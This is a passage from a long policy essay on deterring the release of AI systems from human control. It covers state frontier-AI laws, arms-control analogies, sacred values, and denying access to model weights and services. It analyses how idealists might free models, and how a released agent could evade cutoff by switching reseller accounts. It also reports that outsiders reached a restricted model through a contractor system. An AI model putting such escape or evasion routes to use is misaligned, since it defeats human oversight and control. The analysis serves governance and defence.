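California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

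New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also requires published frameworks from developers with revenue above $500 million, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed a tougher bill, which allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million and barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after legislators agreed to cut the fines and drop that ban.

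Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

None of the three laws limits what an AI may do without human approval. California's SB 53 comes closest. It requires a developer's framework to address the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it later, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Even if SB 53 had covered Anthropic's original promise to pause, Anthropic could have dropped it by publishing the change and its reasons.

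The fines are small compared with the companies' revenue. The smallest company that SB 53 treats as large takes in $1 million about every 17.5 hours, and a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much every 26 minutes. If handing over its decisions raised the smaller company's revenue by 2%, or $10 million a year, the company would still be $9 million better off after a $1 million fine, even if the state caught it every time. Breaking these laws can cost more than that, because fines can add up over several violations and an incident report may help an injured person sue, but the total is still far below what the game requires.

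Disclosure works better on the cautious firm, which only wants to know what its rivals are doing. It can learn something about their precautions from published frameworks and independent audits, and Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that this kind of information is safe to share. California's incident reports are less useful to it because they go to the state, not the public.

### Laws that do limit the machine

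The European Union first restricted automated decisions in a 1995 directive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced that directive in 2018, and its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person consents. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 4% is $800 million, or 800 times California's maximum for one violation.

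The word "solely" seems to give companies a reason to add a person who signs everything. In 2023 the EU's highest court made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score, and a bank decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score could itself count as the automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. This is one of the few legal answers to the problem of an AI that officially only advises. But proving how heavily a bank relies on a score requires studying many of its decisions, and few regulators have the staff to do that for every company that uses AI.

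A law can also put limits on the machine itself. Under a US rule from 2010, brokers must run automatic checks that block orders above preset limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight Capital $12 million in 2013 because its checks had been inadequate on the morning of its accident. An automatic check is nearly as fast as the software it restrains, so a broker gains little by leaving it out, and the rule is much easier to enforce. If the gain from cheating falls from 2 to 0.5, a fine of 10 deters cheating at any detection rate above 5%. But a person no longer judges the individual order, and an automatic check catches only the kinds of mistake its designers thought of.

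### Who gains from a slowdown?

In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges that critics of his calls for regulation accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which an industry, usually its biggest firms, bends regulation to serve itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspect that the real reason for the call to slow down may be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending their investors' money.

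Rules often favour big companies. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion and 4% for one that brings in $500 million. The state laws limit this disadvantage by exempting smaller developers from most requirements, but a start-up that grows past the threshold suddenly has to pay.

The charge fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. A waiting period holds back whoever has the strongest model and gives everyone else time to catch up, so it would be odd for a leading company to request one if it only wanted to protect its lead. Amodei also wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every regulation, and to leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company seeking protection from the law would normally ask for less liability and a single weak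 national rule. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with Amodei on both liability and state laws, although he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

The suspicion that companies support a slowdown for financial reasons is harder to dismiss, because a company that is spending heavily would save money if everyone slowed down together. But a rule that benefits companies can still be a good one. In the two-firm game, both firms want the fine because it raises their scores from 3 to 6. The public needs to know whether the rule also makes the AI safer, and a self-interested company can be right about that. Because the companies stand to gain, though, someone else should write the details.

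### Talks on autonomous weapons

No law can bind rival states the way SB 53 binds companies in California. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a United Nations treaty on inhumane weapons. The group holding these talks works by consensus, so any country can block a result. It had a mandate to draft the elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

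Many countries outside that group support rules. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for further talks, with Russia among the three opposed. A year later, the United States joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee. Most of the countries that voted for the resolutions do not build the most advanced weapons, so a treaty among them would not bind the main competitors.

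Agreements between the United States and China have therefore mattered more than the UN. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two countries set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the same terms.

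Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

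On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both countries meant it, this would go well beyond the promise about nuclear weapons. But the report relies on one side's account in an interview, whereas both governments announced the September agreement.

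"Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers both an officer who orders each strike and one who watches a screen and could in theory interrupt. An army could move all its weapons from the first arrangement to the second without breaking the promise. A stricter agreement might set a minimum time for reviewing each target, but it would need exceptions for missile defence, and each side would still want to check the other's software.

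The incident channel is less ambitious and may do more good. If a fault causes an AI agent from one country to break into the other's power grid, the victim could mistake it for an attack. A quick, credible explanation through the channel might prevent retaliation. Neither side would have to reveal how any weapon works, so neither has much reason to cheat.

### Two treaties

Arms control is a rough test of what verification adds. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side told the other where its missiles were and let inspectors watch their destruction. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

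The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. According to the United States, Russia was testing a banned missile by the end of that decade. Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. The timing suggests that inspections had helped, though Russia's interests had also changed, because by then China and others of Russia's neighbours that had never signed the treaty had many missiles of the banned kind.

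The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed much sooner. It banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

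The United States, by contrast, had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders thought they had little military use. A state that expects to gain nothing by cheating will keep an agreement even without inspectors. The Soviet leaders apparently expected to gain a lot, and assumed the Americans were cheating too.

An agreement to keep humans reviewing AI decisions would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, and more like a ban on biological weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, which are large and made in factories. But a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and a drone that waits for human approval can stop waiting after a software update. Inspectors could look for indirect signs, such as weapons that fire too soon after spotting a target for anyone to have checked it, but these would mostly appear once a war had begun. This is one reason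 proposals for AI agreements often focus on chips, which inspectors can count.

### Secret cheating and rivals outside the agreement

A company may find it harder to keep a secret than the Soviet Union did. If a firm quietly stops reviewing its AI's decisions, many of its employees will know. Suppose that 50 know and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, far above the 20% that a fine of 10 requires. The whistleblower protections in SB 53 may therefore slow a race more than its fines do, if they make employees more willing to speak. They would have a larger effect if the law also prohibited firms from ending that review.

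The same calculation fails in a country where the police would arrest the whistleblower. Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet programme, but Western governments had no clear account of it until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. An agreement with an authoritarian state therefore needs inspectors or technical evidence, while one between companies in a free country can rely partly on their employees to report violations.

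Rivals who never join an agreement are a different problem. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. The same objection applies to his own plan. If American companies are six months ahead of a rival that ignores the waiting period, two 90-day waits will use up the whole lead. The companies could keep some of their lead after one wait, or several short ones, but not after an indefinite series. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. How long that remains true depends on the size of the lead, which is uncertain.

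This objection need not defeat a rule that imposes only a modest burden, though Vinge thought it defeated any ban. Brokers in the American stock market must run automatic checks, but they have not lost the market to traders who run none, because anyone who trades there must follow the rule. A country with a large market can likewise require human review or automatic limits from every company that sells to its citizens, wherever the company is based. It cannot use market access to impose these rules on a foreign army, or on a foreign laboratory that uses its best models only to build better ones.

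## How much hold do agreements and laws have on a committed idealist?

A verified truce removes a competitor's reason to hand control to an AI, but it wouldn't deter the programmer described at the start, who wants to free a captive model regardless of what other laboratories do.

Suppose, in invented units, that a successful release is worth 20 to the programmer and that no penalty can exceed 10, because courts in a free country limit how severely they punish anyone. The programmer then gains at least 10 even if punishment is certain. Better detection did a lot to restrain the two firms in the race, but it cannot deter this programmer, because it only makes punishment more likely.

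Making a release less likely to succeed helps deter an idealist. Suppose the idealist values a successful release at 20. If limits on access to the model cut the chance of success to 20%, the expected gain falls to 4. If the police catch half of those who try, a penalty of 10 amounts to an expected penalty of 5, which is enough to outweigh the gain and deter the attempt.

| Chance that the release succeeds | Expected gain | Left after an expected penalty of 5 | Left after a certain penalty of 10 |
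|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −1 | −6 |

Strategists call the threat of a later penalty *deterrence by punishment*, and use *deterrence by denial* for cases where people hold back because the act is unlikely to succeed. A penalty that doesn't deter someone who is able to steal the weights may deter the same person once the company guards the weights well.

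Some people do not care about punishment at all. They still expect to gain 4 when one attempt in five succeeds, so they will try, and only denial can stop them. Denial also has to keep working, because the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The police can still help by arresting the programmer after the first failure, which prevents a second attempt and keeps the chance of success at 20%.

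### The most optimistic person decides

An agreement never to free a powerful AI holds only if everyone who could free one keeps it, whereas a treaty between two armies depends on just two parties. If 100 people each independently have a 1% chance of releasing a model, the chance of at least one release is 63%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain how well-meaning people can produce this result. In their model, everyone wants to act only if the act would benefit the world, but each person's estimate of the benefit contains a random error. Suppose the act is harmful, with a value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Any one person then has about a 16% chance of judging the act to be good. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with 20 it is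 about 97%. Even though nobody is selfish or biased towards acting, the most optimistic member's estimate decides whether the act happens, much as an auction goes to the bidder who most overestimates what the item is worth.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They could pool what they know, or defer to a law or a vote. If they cannot talk to one another, each can require a larger apparent benefit before acting. In one example, where both the true values and the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 1, each of two people should act only if the benefit looks greater than 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

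This argument could persuade even an idealist who doesn't fear prison. If hundreds of colleagues have worked with the same AI and none has freed it, some of them may have noticed something the idealist missed. They may also just be timid or care about different things. The argument works best when people share a goal and disagree about the facts. If the idealist thinks an AI's suffering counts as much as a human's and the colleagues think it counts for nothing, neither averaging their opinions nor taking a vote will correct an error. Bostrom and colleagues accept that it may be wrong to consult only the people able to act when millions of others will feel the effects, and a liberationist would count the AI among those affected.

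The paper also discusses an awkward historical example. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most people with the same clearance presumably thought it wrong to do so. Many people are now glad he did. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the paper's concession that past experience does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier generations may have been too deferential for other reasons.

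The paper's closest case to a self-sustaining agent is a failure. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. The rabbits needed no further help from him to multiply, like an agent that pays for its own copies.

### Easy nukes and first strikes

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) also distinguishes between dangers from a few unusual people and dangers from ordinary people with bad incentives. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated by default, where devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity. To avoid this, states would need far stronger means of policing individuals, governing one another, or both.

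Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment imagines that physics was different and anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Almost everyone would refrain from using one, but in a large population a few people would use one regardless of the consequences for themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual". In a second scenario, "safe first strike", two powerful states with normal motives each have reason to attack before the other does. In a third, a worse version of global warming, millions of people each gain a little from something that ruins everyone when they all do it.

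States that fear a first strike need a reliable way to make and enforce agreements. Police who can watch everybody inside one country do not help, because the state itself has the incentive to strike. Easy nukes require police who can stop a person before the act. Bostrom thinks deterrence would be inadequate in that case even if every offender were certain to get caught, which matches the top row of the table above.

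In Bostrom's terms, competition between armies resembles the first strike, and the gradual handover of many small decisions resembles the warming. Ideological release is closest to easy nukes, but the fit is imperfect. An idealist who frees an AI usually hopes it will do good, and the results so far have been a chatbot with a bitcoin wallet and some short-lived sellers of meme coins. The easy nukes category requires either that extreme harm be moderately easy to cause or that moderate harm be extremely easy to cause. A freed AI would meet that condition only if it were far more dangerous than the ones freed so far.

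This matters because the remedy Bostrom describes is drastic. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones while AI looks for signs of forbidden activity. He presents this as what safety might require in the worst case, and deliberately leaves most of the objections to other writers. One objection especially relevant to AI is that surveillance on that scale would give many more people reason to distrust concentrated power, which is why decentralists want agents that nobody can switch off.

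Bostrom also doubts that changing people's minds would help much. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%, since for all anyone knows one person could be enough to cause a catastrophe. But the benefit depends on how many people have the means. If 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of releasing a model, at least one release is almost certain, and persuading half of them not to still leaves the chance above 99%. If only 100 people can do it, persuading half lowers the chance from 63% to 39%. Bostrom thinks that while a technology still needs special equipment or skill, screening the staff of the few laboratories that have it could make a real difference for some years.

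### What money does to a sacred value

The units in the table are based on the assumption that idealists weigh releasing an AI against the penalty for it, but some may refuse to. Psychologists call something a "sacred value" if a person will not trade it for any material benefit, and a set of experiments tested what happens when someone offers a trade anyway.

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its ally Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises they were asked about. Absolutists, who rejected any such compromise however much their people stood to gain, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and over 80% of the refugees.

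The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of a peace deal. In one experiment, the basic version asked settlers to accept that Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and take in no refugees. A sweetened version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third version, the Palestinians also gave up their claim to a right of return, which they held sacred. Since the basic deal already kept the refugees out, this concession changed almost nothing in practice.

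Money made the deal more acceptable to participants who were not absolutists, but it increased absolutists' anger and support for violent opposition. With the symbolic concession, the odds that absolutist settlers would strongly support a violent response were about a quarter of those under the basic deal, and the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students were roughly halved. Participants did not think the concession made the deal more likely to succeed, so increased hope of peace does not seem to explain the effect.

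The deals were hypothetical, and the experiments measured what people said, not what they did. Many of the statistical tests looked for an effect only in the predicted direction (one-tailed tests), which makes significance easier to reach. Most importantly for laws, Ginges and colleagues offered rewards but made no threats. In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) extends the argument to threats, saying that making the consequences of violence too severe is unlikely to dissuade "devoted actors". But he is writing about fighters whose identity has merged with that of their group. A programmer who acts alone has no comrades to let down, and may find it easier to back out.

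Nobody has run such an experiment on people who want to free an AI. Their cause is new, but new causes can become sacred too. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study by Morteza Dehghani and colleagues, which found that Iran's nuclear programme had become sacred to some Iranians despite having no long history. Material offers seemed liable to backfire there too.

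More recent work on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict is more encouraging about offering practical benefits. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (2025) reports that representative samples of both peoples preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. The most popular deals offered tangible improvements such as freedom of movement. However, a peace deal that most people want can survive the opposition of a minority of absolutists, while a single absolutist can cause a ban on freeing AI to fail.

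### Zimmermann's encryption program

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and peace activist in Colorado, published the powerful encryption program PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) on principle, while the legal threat was growing. He wanted dissidents and ordinary people to be able to send messages that no government could read. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and banned its export without a licence. The maximum penalty was 51 months in jail, according to Charles Arthur of The Independent.

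A 1991 Senate bill included a non-binding resolution that, had it become law, would have required manufacturers to give the government a way to read encrypted messages. Philip Zimmermann says in a court statement, *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, that he released his encryption program, PGP, because he wanted Americans to have it "before it became illegal to use it". According to Reason's *Snoopy Joe Biden Accidentally Inspired PGP Encryption*, he had never found time to finish the program until the bill appeared. He then worked on it day and night, dropped his plans to build a business around it, and felt he had to "change the facts on the ground". He missed five mortgage payments in a row, according to Brookings' *How Joe Biden Accidentally Helped Us All E-Mail in Private*.

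So the threat of a law hastened the release that the law would have forbidden. Governments that plan to ban open-weight models or unstoppable agents face the same problem, because idealists can judge from a long public debate how much time they have left to release them.

Existing law influenced how Zimmermann released PGP. In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), he recalls sending the program to friends to upload and asking one of them to mark the posting "US only". The program spread around the world anyway. The customs service investigated him for three years, and officers detained and questioned him at an airport near Washington in November 1994. In January 1996, prosecutors closed the case without charging anyone or explaining why.

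In *News Release* (Dubois, 1996), Zimmermann's lawyer gave several possible reasons why the government did not prosecute him. Zimmermann may not have broken the law, or the government may have feared that a court would rule either that posting software on an American site was not an export or that the export law was unconstitutional. Dubois also warned that exporting encryption was still illegal and that others would probably face prosecution.

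The PGP case suggests that export law does little to control something people can copy, and that a prosecutor may hesitate to test a doubtful law on a sympathetic defendant. It is poor evidence that punishment fails to deter idealists, because the law was uncertain, Zimmermann took some care to obey it, and he was never punished. He gave up money and risked prison, but we don't know whether he would have published if prison had been certain.

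The case of PGP also favours the idealists in one respect. Zimmermann told the court that Amnesty International used the encryption program, and that it had protected witnesses to abuses in Burma and Guatemala. Most people now use strong encryption every day without knowing it. An idealist who frees an AI may expect to be vindicated in the same way. But an encryption program does nothing until someone runs it, and its users can stop if it turns out to be harmful. An AI agent that earns its own money may keep operating even after everyone has changed their minds about freeing it.

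### Hosts, funders and helpers

*Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that liability may not deter people who release agents out of ideology, curiosity or malice, especially when doing so is cheap. Liability also works best when a court can hold an owner responsible, but an agent may keep running after its maker is no longer involved. On this view, regulation would reduce lawful releases but not anonymous ones.

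The paper supports this with Truth Terminal and Spore.fun, but neither is a good test. Ayrey gives interviews under his own name, Phala advertised its project, and no law seems to have forbidden what they were doing. Their projects show that people will release partly independent agents when they are free to do so, but they are weak evidence of what the same people would do if they could go to prison for it.

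Little existing law is aimed at stopping people from freeing an AI on principle. In the United States, stealing a company's secret model weights can count as theft of trade secrets, which carries up to ten years in prison. But that offence requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and a defendant who wanted only to free the model might deny having that intent. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, gives it money and lets it run usually needs no permission, and none of the three state laws on frontier AI addresses people who do this.

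A law can work without deterring the idealist, because most releases depend on other people, few of whom share the idealist's commitment. A hosting company, for example, answers to shareholders and can be found at its registered address. *Self-Sovereign Agent* suggests holding people liable if they materially help to deploy a self-sovereign agent or profit from it, particularly when they have left out required safeguards. It also proposes letting courts freeze or seize the agent's funds. That would work for money held by an exchange or a bank, but the paper notes that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the network level.

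Laws that punish helpers lower an idealist's chance of success, whether or not the idealist fears punishment. However, the idealist needs only one helper of each kind. Suppose the idealist can ask ten hosting companies, and a new law makes each 90% likely to refuse. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If each is 99% likely to refuse, the chance falls to just under 10%. The law must therefore make nearly every host careful, but some hosts will be in countries without such a law.

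Institutions tend to ask first, even when they sympathize. In January 1995, before publishing a book containing all of PGP's code, MIT Press asked the State Department to confirm that the book was exempt from export controls. When no answer came, it wrote again to say it would go ahead, and it published the book that March. A clear refusal might have stopped the publisher, but the department never gave one. Zimmermann's helpers also faced legal risk. Prosecutors investigated a second person, whom the lawyers declined to name and who also needed a lawyer.

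### Believers who would rather not go to prison

The claim that laws have little hold on committed idealists is partly true by definition. The practical question is how many of the people who believe in freeing AI would accept severe personal consequences to do it.

In the earlier example, 2,000 people had access to a model's weights, 100 of them thought it ought to be free, and two would risk prison to free it. Suppose that 50 of the 100 would free it if there were no penalty. The law then deters 48 of those 50, so it has a large effect even on idealists, but either of the remaining two could free the model alone.

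These numbers are invented, but real cases follow the same pattern. Observers see the person who leaks or publishes but not the colleagues who considered it and decided against it, so anyone who judges the power of the law by Ellsberg and Zimmermann is looking only at people it failed to deter. Ellsberg is famous partly because he was so unusual. He faced charges carrying up to 115 years in prison until a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct.

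Agreements between laboratories can also influence these less committed believers, though indirectly. Some successionists, such as Faggella, would welcome a treaty that slowed the race. Someone who would free an AI because the company doesn't take safety seriously might also wait if outside evaluators were working there. A liberationist would be harder to satisfy, and might object that a long pause prolongs the model's confinement.

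### Professional norms, argument and concessions

Professional norms have the best record. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines. In the following decades, a group of journals agreed to screen papers that might help someone make biological weapons.

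The biologists knew one another, depended on the same funders and expected to resume their work soon. A programmer who thinks a model is suffering has less reason to wait, and a stranger with a downloaded model may not belong to any profession. Norms sometimes fail even among professionals. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until the safety problems had been solved and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it, apparently believing he would be a pioneer. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, but by then the children had been born. AI researchers have no comparable moratorium on agents that nobody can stop.

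People often argue with would-be liberators and successionists, and some of them change their minds. Shapiro, for example, used to believe that AI should succeed humanity. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, or whether those who change their minds were ever likely to act. Argument probably works better while a belief is still an opinion about consciousness or risk, before it becomes sacred. *Reframing Sacred Values* suggests that even later, reframing the issue can sometimes allow progress in a dispute where bargaining cannot.

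Companies have also made concessions on AI welfare, though mainly for other reasons. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, citing the possibility that their welfare matters. It later promised to keep the weights of its released models. If liberationists respond as the settlers and refugees did, such gestures might calm them more than a pay rise would. But in those experiments the other side made painful concessions, giving up something sacred or apologizing for past wrongs. Storing files costs little, and a liberationist may see it as just part of keeping the models captive.

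A concession could even backfire by persuading more people that the model is a victim. If a company admits that its AI may have interests, some employees will ask why it still sells the AI's labour. Suppose a welfare policy halves the share of believers who would act, from one in 50 to one in 100, but doubles the share of staff who believe the model is a victim, from 5% to 10%. Of the 2,000 people with access, two would still risk prison to free it. Nobody has measured either effect. Researchers could start with Ginges and colleagues' method, offering sympathizers different hypothetical policies and comparing how strongly they approve of someone who frees the model anyway.

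## Can control of access keep powerful models from people who would free them?

Even someone whom no penalty deters can't free a model without first getting one. There are three ways to do that: download a model that its developer has published, use a company's service under false pretences, or take the weights from inside a laboratory. Downloading is so easy that most people who want to free an AI may never try anything else.

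### Downloading a model

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of ability, put the average gap at four months for the first part of 2026. Its *Open-weight models*, a list of findings, gives about three months as of October 2025. For skill at cyberattacks, Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate is six to seven months.

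How far open models trail closed ones depends on the test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, examines GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step break-in that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten where they are private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer gap is probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker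 at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models.

Running a large open-weight model takes expensive machines, but smaller models also catch up with the best ones. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models equal to the best from six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the lag may be longer in real use, because developers often tune small models to particular tests. Someone with such a card can run these models without a cloud company, which might ask for identification.

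Access control therefore only delays people who would free powerful models. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the model that reached 41.3% on the index of freelance projects. If open models stay four months behind, anyone will be able to download an equally capable model in March 2027. If the true gap is eight to ten months, that will happen between July and September. AISI cautions that past gaps do not show whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026, so either estimate could be wrong.

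The delay may be shorter than these figures for an agent that has to cover its own costs. AISI compared what two models cost on tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, cost 28 cents. The agent described earlier, which wrote product descriptions, lost $2 a day while spending $9 a day on its model. At DeepSeek's relative price, it would spend about 20 cents a day and gain nearly $7, provided customers accepted its work as often as before. An idealist who wants to free an agent that can support itself therefore has little reason to wait for the best model.

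The gap doesn't matter to a liberationist who wants to free Claude in particular, because Claude's weights stay out of reach for as long as Anthropic guards them. Closed weights therefore hold back this person much longer than someone who would free any good model.

How much the delay helps depends on what people do with it. AISI calls it "preparation time", when defenders can use the strongest closed models to repair their systems before attackers get something similar. The companies that host and pay agents could use the same months to learn to detect and cut off agents that nobody controls. They are already somewhat behind. Epoch AI reports that by October 2026, GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

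The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it, monitor how people use it, or ban anyone from using it, and users can remove its safeguards. GLM-5.2 had few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. A government could forbid companies to publish models above some level of ability, and most companies would obey. But the law would have to cover China as well as the United States, and people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

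### Using a company's service

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale, because it was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that about 150 organizations received it. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start.

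In June the company released the next version in two forms, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, passes questions on some dangerous topics to a weaker model. Mythos lacks some of those safeguards, and at first only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it. By November, Anthropic was inviting organizations to apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Users of both models have to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days, which helps it detect attacks spread over many requests, according to VKTR. OpenAI also allows only vetted researchers and partners to use its models for hacking without restrictions, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes.

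Mythos Preview did help defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws, according to Outlook Respawn. But Security Magazine reports that members of a private online forum gained access to it on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) says that they came in through a system linked to a contractor, and that Anthropic was investigating. One security executive said that the intruders had reportedly only changed the name of a model in a request. If so, they needed little skill. Every organization in such a programme also adds its own contractors, and with them more possible ways in.

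The intruders could use Mythos, but they had no copy of it. An idealist who lies to get an account wouldn't have a copy either. Truth Terminal's maker partly got around this by training an open model on conversations with a version of Claude, a form of distillation. Distillation can give a new model much of a strong model's skill, but the original stays where it was.

Resellers make it harder to cut an agent off. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the spread of hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API is the connection through which one program uses another, and these resellers sell access that the company that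 owns the model has not authorized. An agent could buy from them too, and move to a new account whenever the company closed the old one. If each account lasted ten days and a replacement cost $20, staying connected would cost $2 a day, which would wipe out the profit of an agent that made $2 a day. Closing accounts quickly can therefore bankrupt an agent even if the company never finds out who is behind it.

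The verification programmes hardly affect ideological release, because they screen people who want help with hacking or biology. An agent that writes for online shops can run on Fable, which Anthropic sells to everyone. To stop such agents, a provider would have to look for different signs, such as an account that works around the clock for months and pays from a wallet no person seems to control.

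### Taking the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND described five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
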